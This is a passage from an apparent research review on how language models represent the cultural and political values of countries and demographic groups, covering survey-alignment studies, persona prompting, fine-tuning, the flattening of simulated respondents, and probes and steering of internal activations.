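Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in three ways. In the default condition, the model received the question as written and completed a sentence that began "my answer would be". In the second, the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would answer. In the third, the researchers translated the question into Russian, Chinese or Turkish and named no country.

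They compared the model's probabilities *P* for the options with a country's response distribution *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$D(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The similarity score is 1 − *D*, averaged over questions. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance is never infinite, but it ignores the order of the options.

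By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named China or Russia, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions didn't have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. On one question, 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent people from publicly calling for violent protests. The model agreed when the prompt named Turkey, but defended free speech when asked in Turkish.

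Durmus and colleagues warn that a model's answers for a named country can rest on stereotypes. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia, so naming the country turned an underestimate of 30 points into an overestimate of 43. The model's explanation was that Russians tend to be conservative about sexuality and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage. Durmus and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little about some countries for the model to learn more than superficial associations.

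Newer models' answers can also move in the wrong direction. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 World Values Survey questions. The prompts named the user's country, asked the model to play someone from that country, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. Mentioning the country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards those people really gave, and the results depended heavily on the type of prompt.

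### Which countries models match by default

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the answers of five popular models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) made a broader comparison, using eight models and 144 World Values Survey questions across 66 countries and territories. The models wrote out the percentage of people who would choose each option, and the researchers calculated the alignment score used with OpinionQA.

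GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best, followed by Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. It matched Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) worst, and also did poorly on Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how closely the average of all the countries' answers matched each country's own answers. This group-blind baseline was closer than the models for most countries, and three of the eight models didn't beat it for any country. Even DeepSeek-R1's high scores for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were below the baseline, because people in those countries answer much like the world average.

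### Asking in a country's own language

To test whether language can steer a model, Liu and colleagues chose ten countries where the World Values Survey had used a single language. They took the questions from the official translations. The table shows some of the alignment scores, averaged over the eight models.

| Country | English, no country named | Own language, no country named | English, country named | Own language, country named |
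|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

In Liu and colleagues' averages, using a country's language works about as well as naming the country. It works better for Japan and Vietnam and slightly worse for South Korea and Uruguay, while using both works best in all six countries. Spanish has little effect for Uruguay, probably because it could equally suggest Argentina, Chile or Mexico. Liu and colleagues report that using the country's language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons and conclude that it steers models more effectively than existing methods, which is a stronger claim than the averages support.

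For GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, naming the country made more difference than using its language. Its alignment with China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the question was in Chinese, to 0.895 when an English prompt named China, and to 0.898 when a Chinese prompt named China. Using German without naming Germany slightly lowered its alignment with Germany.

Translation did better in Liu and colleagues' study than in Durmus and colleagues', partly because the two studies defined success differently. Durmus and colleagues checked whether the answers became more similar to the target country's than to any other country's, while Liu and colleagues checked only whether they moved closer to the target country's. Both results can be true. Even in Vietnamese, the eight models matched Vietnam (0.837) less well than they matched Chile in English with no country named (0.881).

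The instructions also differed. Liu and colleagues told the models to estimate percentages from their "understanding of how humans may respond". In a Vietnamese prompt, "humans" presumably means Vietnamese people. The 2023 prompt asked for the model's own answer, and an assistant may have the same opinions in every language.

Using token probabilities in 2023 could have hidden a small effect. When Durmus and colleagues' model had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of only 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. A model with such extreme probabilities can shift slightly toward the Russian view without visibly changing its answers. The percentages that models state in writing are less extreme than their token probabilities.

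The choice of model probably matters too. The 2023 model had learned mostly from English text, while Liu and colleagues chose multilingual models. In their tests of six sizes of Qwen2.5, the two smallest matched China less closely in Chinese than in English, and the four larger ones matched it more closely in Chinese. Translation quality is a less likely explanation. The 2023 model translated the questions itself, but native speakers rated samples of its translations 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5 on average. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

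In a third study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models and found that asking for a named culture's perspective improved the match with human respondents more than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. GPT-5's results for China and Germany suggest a similar pattern.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models gave more culturally appropriate responses when the prompt stated the cultural context. Writing to a model in a culture's language is apparently not enough to make it use all the information it has about that culture.

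### Personas built from measured values

A country's name is an indirect guide to what its people value. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, described people's values directly, using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived the map from the World Values Survey. It places people on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression.

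To simulate Moldova, for example, Abels and colleagues sampled Moldovan respondents and took each person's answers to the ten survey items behind the map. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The model under test received one person's sentences at a time and gave a probability for each possible answer to a new question. The researchers then averaged these probabilities over everyone in the sample.

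Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, were tested on 35 other World Values Survey questions for ten countries. The error is the difference between a country's real and predicted mean answers, divided by the length of the answer scale.

| Prompt | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person, no country | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.164 |
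| Country named | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Demographic personas | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.138 |
| Value personas | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.108 |

On a scale from 1 to 10, the average error is about 1.4 points when the prompt names the country and about 1 point when it uses value personas. Value personas help most for countries that models represent badly by default. Naming the country helps much less on average and makes the predictions for Iceland worse.

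These errors compare only averages. The simulated answers still varied much less than real ones, so Abels and colleagues corrected them afterwards. If the model gives option *k*, with value *r<sub>k</sub>*, a probability of *p<sub>k</sub>*, the corrected probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

Raising *T* above 1 spreads the answers out, but it also pulls their mean towards the middle of the scale. The researchers chose *β* to restore the original mean. They set *T* for each question using real answers to the other questions, and the corrected answers varied about as much as people's do.

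### A few shared scales or a view for each country

Value personas worked almost as well when the prompt left out the person's nationality, but leaving it out made a much larger difference to demographic personas. The result for value personas fits the compact form of *f(x, g)* better than one stored view per country that the model needs the country's name to find, in which case a profile without the name should work badly. Under the compact form, a Ghanaian and a Swede with the same ten answers would get the same predictions, and their countries would differ mainly in how many people of each kind they contain.

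However, the profiles also give the model real answers from the target population, which a country's name doesn't. Some of these answers are close to the test questions. For instance, a profile may include someone's view of homosexuality, and a test question may be about whether divorce is justifiable. A simple regression on the same ten answers might predict just as well, and Abels and colleagues didn't compare their method with one. They also point out that the cultural map is well studied, so models may have been trained on text about which attitudes go together. In that case, the reports account could explain much of the success. Nine of the ten countries also lie at the outer edge of the map, where its two scales should be most useful.

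When the models received the survey answers as raw question-and-answer pairs, their errors were substantially larger and they relied heavily on nationality. The format should have mattered less if the models were placing people on a few scales, because they should be able to do that from either format. In Wang and colleagues' American experiments, models similarly followed a demographic label more readily than a person's earlier answers.

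Another detail supports the idea that models use shared scales. The sentences worked better when their wording discouraged broader conclusions, for example that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything. Without this wording, the models seem to have inferred too much from each answer. A model with only a few scales would tend to do this, because every answer would change its estimate of the person's general outlook. But a model could also learn such stereotypes from its training text.

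Even on the favourable reading, the results with value personas are evidence only against the idea that a model stores values separately for each country. A model could still keep a separate evaluation for each kind of person, such as religious traditionalists or secular liberals, and use the profile to choose one. It would be more informative to find and change the model's internal directions for cultural values, or to check whether its simulated answers to different questions correlate as real people's answers do.

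### Fine-tuning on the worst-matched groups

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried to correct a model's answers for the groups it matched worst. They tested three small models, one American, one Polish and one Chinese, on 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. The countries were the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the latest World Values Survey has no Polish data.

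The only test question was how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The table shows the average distance from the real answers (1 minus the alignment score), so lower is better.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (American) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
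| Qwen3-4B (Chinese) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its own country, and Qwen was furthest from China. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for Chinese people, 52% of whom choose 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that post-training made low answers less likely because human raters find them disrespectful, but they didn't test a base version of the model. Qwen was also much smaller than the other two models.

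The five groups that Bielik represented worst were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the model on each group's most common answers to 236 questions, none of which were about religion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training, the distance for the five groups on the question about God was 16.8% lower on average.

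The training also changed Bielik's answers for other groups. The average distance between its answers and those of Slovak groups fell from 0.249 to 0.217, but for Chinese groups it rose from 0.173 to 0.250. After training, the five groups Bielik represented least accurately were all older Chinese people. The average distance across all 63 groups increased by about 0.013, making the model slightly worse overall. The same procedure failed for Qwen. The five groups it represented least accurately were all Chinese, and after training on them, its answers for those groups were 13.9% further from the real ones, while its answers for Americans improved.

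Czolgowski and Iyasele think the training raised Bielik's answers for every group, which improves them for religious Slovaks and worsens them for secular Chinese people. In the formula *f(x, g) = m(x) + d(x, g)*, that would change the common verdict *m* rather than the American departure *d*. If the model stored each country's values separately, training on Americans should not have changed its answers for Chinese people. But the training may have made Bielik favour higher numbers on every question, which would reveal little about how it represents values.

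Suh and colleagues' fine-tuning did carry over to new groups. They trained on 22 groups at once, so their models had to use the group label to predict the answers well. All of Bielik's training examples came from Americans, so limiting the correction to Americans would not have improved its predictions during training.

### The worst-served countries and the text about them

Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh are consistently among the countries that models match worst by default. Of the ten countries Abels and colleagues studied, the worst matched were Jordan, Ghana and Moldova. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortage of text, since English and Spanish are widespread online while the worst-matched countries mostly use languages with non-Latin scripts.

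The amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1 handles Chinese well, yet it matched China much less closely than Mongolia, which surely accounts for far less of its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned about Mongolia indirectly, from regional media or text in other languages. A simpler explanation is that Mongolians answer much like the world average, so a model that gives average answers will match them even if its training data contained nothing about Mongolia. Such a model will be a poor match for a country with unusual opinions, however much text about that country it was trained on.

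A model that matches a country's values poorly by default may still have information about them. Naming China raised GPT-5's alignment by 0.061, compared with 0.010 for Chile, which the model already matched well. In Abels and colleagues' tests, naming the country reduced the error most for Jordan and Ghana, but the error for Ghana was still about one and a half times that for the United Kingdom. A lack of training text about Ghana may explain some of this difference, but neither study measured how much text about each country the models were trained on.

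## Where simulated groups differ from real ones

Two models can be equally far from a group's real answers for different reasons. One may get the average right but leave out the disagreement within the group, while the other may vary as much as people do but combine opinions that don't usually go together in that group. The kind of error is a clue to what a model stores. A model that represents groups by adjusting a concept should make systematic errors, while one that stores each group's values separately should make more haphazard errors, mostly about obscure groups.

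### Too little disagreement within a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. People and models answered questions in their own words on topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Each model wrote 100 answers per question for each identity. Participants then placed their own answers on a five-point scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers on the same scale.

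All four models gave less varied answers than people, on every question and by nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about how hard it is when others ignore a person's pronouns. Real non-binary participants described more complicated situations, such as being transmasculine and using both "he" and "they".

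If a model's answers vary less than real people's, anyone who uses them to plan a survey will underestimate how many people to recruit, because the number needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance of their answers. If the model's answers have a fifth of the real variance, a pollster who needs 500 people will recruit 100. If a survey of 500 would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a survey of 100 will miss it about three times in four.

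Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they think discourages a range of answers by rewarding likely text. For pretraining, this seems to be wrong. Suppose 70% of a group's members write "agree" and 30% write "disagree". If the model gives "agree" a probability of *p*, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1 - p)$$

The loss is lowest (0.61) when *p* is 0.7 and rises to 1.39 when *p* is 0.99. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for leaving out the minority, so the uniformity probably has another cause.

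Flattening is hard to explain with a simple version of the reports account, since a model that repeats poll results should repeat the minority's share too. But GPT-4o could describe a distribution that it failed to sample from, so a model can store the spread of opinion and fail to reproduce it when answering as one person. Uniform answers easily fit the other two accounts if the model evaluates a policy once for the whole group, without simulating individual members.

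### Members as outsiders imagine them

Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to imitate its members, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to what members had written themselves. They used six measures of similarity for each of the four models. On the question about life in America, the answers models gave as White people were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The tendency to resemble outsiders' imitations disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

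The paper's explanation is that people rarely state their identity when they write (White people, for example, seldom mention being White), so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. If this explanation is right, it is evidence against a version of the separate-concepts account in which a model learns each group's values from its members' own writing. It fits the reports account better, because the model seems to respond to a group's label with what others say about the group.

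However, replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. The models had apparently learned something from Black authors that the label didn't bring out.

### Members with unusual opinions

Among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and six models built on Llama 2 can express the views of such people. A prompt might describe a political liberal who supports increased military spending, and the model had to write statements that this person would agree with. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt or the opposite one.

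The researchers took sixty opinions from Pew surveys and paired each with a group that tends to hold it, a group that tends not to, and no group. The table shows how often the models' statements supported the opinion in the prompt.

| Subject of the opinion | No group named | Group that tends to hold it | Group that tends not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
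| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Adding a group label that fitted the person's opinion made almost no difference to the success rate, but the rate averaged 9.7 points lower with a label that didn't fit than with one that did. The models sometimes wrote what a typical member of the group would say, even though the prompt gave the person's actual opinion. On political opinions, GPT-3.5's success rate was 100% without a label and 83.5% with one that didn't fit.

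These models are old, and current ones probably follow such a simple instruction more reliably. But the result was similar in the 2026 experiments, where models given one person's earlier answers and a stranger's profile mostly followed the profile.

An adjustable concept with only a few inputs would make this mistake. If five numbers describe liberals, those numbers imply a view on military spending, and the model has to weigh a single contrary opinion against them. A separate store of liberal values or a stored report about liberals would contain the same typical view. So the result is a problem mainly for a richer version of the adjustable-concept account, in which the input can describe any combination of opinions equally well. It also limits how rigid a separate store could be, since the models wrote the requested political opinion about three times in four even when the label didn't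 fit that opinion.

### Right answers, wrong connections

Suppose 40% of a population supports both gun control and a higher minimum wage, 40% supports neither, 10% supports only gun control and 10% supports only the higher minimum wage. Half the population then supports each policy, and the correlation between the two opinions is 0.6. A model could instead put 25% of its simulated people in each of the four categories. It would still match the population on each question, but the correlation would be zero, and a researcher who used the model would find no political camps.

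Similarly, small errors in a model's estimates of group averages can reverse the correlations that researchers calculate from them. Suppose support for each of two policies is 45%, 50% and 55% in three groups. A model gets the first policy right but gives 55%, 50% and 45% for the second. Its average error across the six estimates is only 3.3 points, but the correlation between the policies across groups changes from 1 to −1.

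*Beyond Marginal Distributions* applies this test to ten groups in the World Values Survey, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives. It compares prompting a small model, Phi-3-mini, to adopt a group's persona with using OpinionGPT, a version of the same model that has a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each group. OpinionGPT's developers trained the adapters on Reddit forums, such as AskAGerman, where members of the group answer questions.

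The researchers sampled 500 answers to each question for each group. They calculated each group's average answer to 175 questions with ordered options and correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. This gave 15,225 correlations to compare with those in the human data. They repeated the test after combining the questions into 12 topics, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. A score of 1 in the table means the pattern of correlations matches the human one perfectly, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

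| | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Human averages, shuffled separately for each question | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One half of the human respondents compared with the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts to the real answers of eight of the ten groups on individual questions, but it did worse at capturing how answers to different questions are connected. The paper suggests that OpinionGPT's separate adapters may have diverged from one another, whereas persona prompts draw on one shared representation.

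OpinionGPT resembles the separate-concepts account by design, since each group has its own weights on top of a common base. Persona prompts preserved the connections better, which they should not have done if ordinary models worked that way too. This is not strong evidence against the separate-concepts account, because Reddit users differ from the surveyed public and the adapters may have faithfully learned the opinions of the wrong people. A score of 0.16 also gives little support to the adjustable-concept account. If that account were right, a few shared scales should connect opinions much as they do in reality.

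GPT-3 reproduced the links between answers far better in Argyle and colleagues' third test, but each prompt in that test included a real person's answers to eleven other questions, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had been given.

### Differences in the wrong direction

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested 640 Korean personas on eight questions from national surveys, each a choice between two policies on the environment or Korea's low birth rate. The researchers compared groups in pairs, such as men with women or one age group with another, and checked which group favoured a policy more. The personas played by GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. Many of the real differences were small, and sampling error may explain some of them. But the personas did no better on the 39 differences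 larger than five points, matching 14 and reversing 19. Five other models matched between 29 and 51 of the 110.

One question asked whether the government should expand childcare services or improve the school curriculum so that families spend less on private education. Among the personas, 88% of the married ones and 60% of the single ones chose childcare. Among real Koreans, 55% of married people and 62% of single people did. The model may have reasonably but wrongly inferred that married people would be more likely to choose childcare because they are more likely to have children.

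The personas did, however, reduce the average error. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 percentage points from the survey results on average. Telling it to answer as a Korean citizen reduced the error to 39 points, and giving it a person's sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. Someone who looked only at these averages might conclude that the model captured how demographic groups differ.

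Another test in the same study was more successful. The researchers built personas from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. The personas included party as well as age, sex, province and occupation. When support for finishing the reactors differed by more than five points between two groups, the models usually identified which group was more in favour. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model. The study doesn't show how much of the better result came from the party label and how much from the subject, a national controversy that people had written a great deal about.

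The first set of results is a problem for the adjustable-concept account, which predicts roughly correct answers even where no text reports a group's opinion. The reports account fits these results better because it predicts failure on obscure policy choices and success on a famous dispute. A defender of the adjustable-concept account could reply that age, sex and education reveal little about these choices, so any general method would struggle. That may explain mistakes about small differences, but it explains the larger ones less convincingly.

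### Gains for some groups, losses for others

A persona prompt can make a model more accurate for some people and less accurate for others while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, two small models answered 31 World Values Survey questions as each of roughly 2,350 real Americans, once with no description of the person and once with up to eight facts about them, such as income, religion and occupation.

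The descriptions slightly lowered the share of Llama-2-13B's answers that exactly matched the person's own, from 37.0% to 36.6%. The share rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people with low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for people with medium incomes. The overall share fell because the medium-income group was about three times as large. The descriptions nearly removed the difference in accuracy between the two groups, partly by making the model less accurate for the larger one.

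The biggest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups. For Qwen3-4B, the share of exact matches fell from 40.9% to 38.3% for the 27 Buddhists and rose from 32.8% to 37.1% for the 15 Orthodox Christians. Few of the changes within groups were statistically significant, and changes of this size could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Results for most questions barely changed, while those for a handful, such as one about confidence in the United Nations, changed the most.

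Mentioning income did not help Llama with medium-income Americans, who are not an obscure group. This is weak evidence against the separate-concepts account, because a separate store of values for that group should have made the mention useful. But true facts about a person should help under any of the three accounts, so a more likely explanation is that these two models have little usable information about the groups in any form.

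### An average outside its own range

If men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and women rate it at 4, the average for men and women together must lie between 2 and 4. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, checked whether models respect this constraint. The models read claims of the kind that circulate as misinformation and rated, on a six-point scale, how much each could harm particular groups. They answered as men, as women and as an average person. For each claim, the researchers calculated the share of men, *q*, that would make the three ratings consistent:

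$$\mu_{\text{average}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1 - q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

The weak test requires *q* to lie between 0 and 1 for most claims on a topic. The strong test requires one value of *q* that fits all the claims on that topic, because the proportion of men in a population doesn't change from one claim about abortion to the next.

Neumann and colleagues ran these tests on 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average opinion. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test when they required consistent ratings on 80% of claims, and 19 passed the strong test.

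A model that used the compact form of the adjustable concept would pass both tests automatically, because its answers are weighted sums of a group's numbers. If the average person's numbers are a mixture of men's and women's, then for every claim *x*

$$f(x, \text{average}) = q\,f(x, \text{men}) + (1 - q)\,f(x, \text{women})$$

Separate stores for men, women and the average person need not be consistent with one another, and neither do reports from three different sources. Of all the failures, this is the clearest evidence against the adjustable-concept account, at least in its compact form.

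When asked for an average opinion, a model may give the assistant's default perspective, which doesn't have to be a mixture of men's and women's views. The weak test is very strict when the two groups nearly agree. A model that gives ratings of 4.0 for men, 4.1 for women and 4.2 for the average person fails, although the last rating is only 0.1 outside the range.

Some models made almost no distinction between men and women, even where real men and women differ. Surveyed women rated claims about abortion about 1.8 points more harmful than surveyed men did. The difference was 0.07 for GPT-4 and −0.10 for GPT-5-mini. Three versions of GPT-3.5 exaggerated it, with differences of 2.1 to 3.4 points. They even produced differences of 0.4 to 0.7 points on harmless control claims, such as that a circle is round.

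Fine-tuning corrected the differences without making the ratings consistent. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the average human ratings of 40 claims for men, for women and for everyone. On other claims, the gap between its simulated men and women no longer differed significantly from the human gap on any topic. However, it passed only 19% of the weak tests, compared with 44% before training. The model seems to have learned the three sets of ratings without learning how they relate, as it would if it stored them separately.

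### How much post-training and prompting explain

Defenders of simulated respondents can argue that some of these failures arise after pretraining or from how researchers ask, and that a model may hold information about a group that its answers don't show. This argument is strongest for flattening, because Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models answered as individuals better than post-trained ones did.

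Liu and colleagues tested two versions of a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained the first only to imitate good replies, then trained the second further on preferences between pairs of replies. The preference training reduced the average difference in meaning between two statements for the same persona from 0.535 to 0.478, and raised the success rate on political opinions unusual for the group from 75.6% to 81.5%. It made the answers more alike but slightly reduced the stereotyping, so the two failures probably have different causes.

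One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested gave answers that were too uniform even though its developers had removed moralising replies from its training data. This doesn't contradict the reply above, because the developers had still trained the model on conversations to act as an assistant, so its answers aren't evidence of how a base model would behave. Wang and colleagues also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

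Flattening may cause some of the other failures too. If a model always gives the same answer for a group, the group's average can only equal one of the answer options, so small differences between groups disappear. Persona prompts often made Phi-3-mini answer this way, which may partly explain why its correlations were so poor. In Korea, 98% of the male personas and 97% of the female ones gave the same answer about how to respond to climate change. Figures this close are of little use for judging what the model has learned about men and women.

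That can't be the whole explanation, because the childcare question divided married and single personas by 28 points in the wrong direction. The personas split most evenly on whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment, and there they matched the real direction in only 10 of 22 comparisons. Changing the format didn't help much. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports between 28 and 54 matches out of 110 when GPT-6-sol could give a neutral answer, chose between labelled options, rated each policy separately or answered at a higher temperature. All of these answers came from individual personas with reasoning turned off, though. The researchers didn't ask the model what percentage of each group would choose each policy, the method that has worked best for post-trained models.

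## Where information about groups sits inside the model

A model can represent a group's values badly because it has learned little about the group, or because it uses little of what it has learned in its answer. Researchers record and alter the model's internal activity to tell these two causes apart.

### Reading and changing the numbers

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers a model computes for a particular text are its activations, while its weights are the same for every text. In Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

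Part of each layer's update comes from attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a prompt says that a respondent is a Democrat, a head can bring that fact to the place where the model is about to answer. Mistral-7B has 32 heads in every layer, 1,024 in all, and each puts out 128 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream *r* with a fixed list *u<sub>v</sub>* for every token *v* it could write next:

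$$P(\text{next token} = v) \propto \exp(u_v \cdot r)$$

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The fixed lists are called unembeddings.

A linear probe uses the same kind of sum to predict something about the text. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained a separate probe on every attention head. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is a head's activation on text *i*, the probe predicts

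$$\hat{y}_i = \theta \cdot x_i$$

and training chooses the weights *θ* that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the true value. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with 128 weights and a few hundred examples could otherwise fit accidents in the data. The researchers then score the probe on examples it has not seen. The language model itself stays as it was.

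The weights *θ* also define a direction, since adding a multiple of *θ* to an activation raises the probe's prediction. Activation steering does this while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and *α* sets how hard to push and which way.

### A left–right direction

Kim and colleagues used their probes to predict DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes. The scores run from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The researchers asked three chat models, each with 7 billion parameters, for a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president). The prompts included the politician's name but not their party.

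In each model, the best single head predicted the scores of unseen politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Shuffling the scores among the politicians lowered the correlation to about 0.15, so the heads don't hold enough numbers to predict arbitrary scores. Probes that can fit curves did no better overall.

The scores are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on politicians, unchanged, to prompts for statements from 400 news outlets. The combined predictions of the 32 best heads correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by panels of human analysts. News outlets have no voting records, so memorised scores can't explain this result.

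The researchers were also able to steer the models' political slant. They had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, pushing them left or right by different amounts, and GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay. The correlation between the push and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering shifted the slant in the intended direction on all nine issues and was most reliable on immigration and abortion. The effect also held for a 2023 car workers' strike that took place after Llama-2's training data ended.

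A push that moves opinions on nine issues at once fits the compact form of *f(x, g)*, where a group's position on this direction is one of the few numbers that describe the group. But under all three accounts, a model has to represent who is speaking. If it stored conservative values separately, the same direction could be the switch that selects that store, and the essays on all nine issues would still move right. A switch should produce a jump, so the steady rise in the average slant of Llama-2's essays as the push got stronger slightly favors a shared scale, though an average can hide jumps in individual essays. Kim and colleagues mainly found how a model encodes the speaker *g*. Probes trained on what a persona prefers or finds moral come closer to the evaluation *f*.

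### From Congress to the European Parliament

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a student paper from Brown University, Nourji (2026) told three models to reverse the letters of American politicians' names, a task that does not involve politics. Probes still predicted the politicians' ideology, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 for the best attention heads. Apparently, the models retrieved information about the politicians' views when they processed the names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, similarly report that models form linear representations of a user's demographics from hints such as a name or an occupation.

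Nourji mainly asked whether the heads that predict ideology in Congress also predict it elsewhere. The European Parliament suits this test because political scientists have scored its members from their votes by much the same method. Nourji trained new probes on the scores of 695 members from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004.

| Best head's correlation with ideology | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
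|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congress, three terms in 1999–2005 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| American names, letter reversal | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The signal is much weaker for European politicians. The age of the data isn't the main reason, because results for members of Congress from the same years were close to those for recent members. Nourji suspects that the models have read less about individual European politicians. For Llama-2 and Qwen, probes predicted an American's ideology from a spelling exercise better than they predicted a European's from a political prompt.

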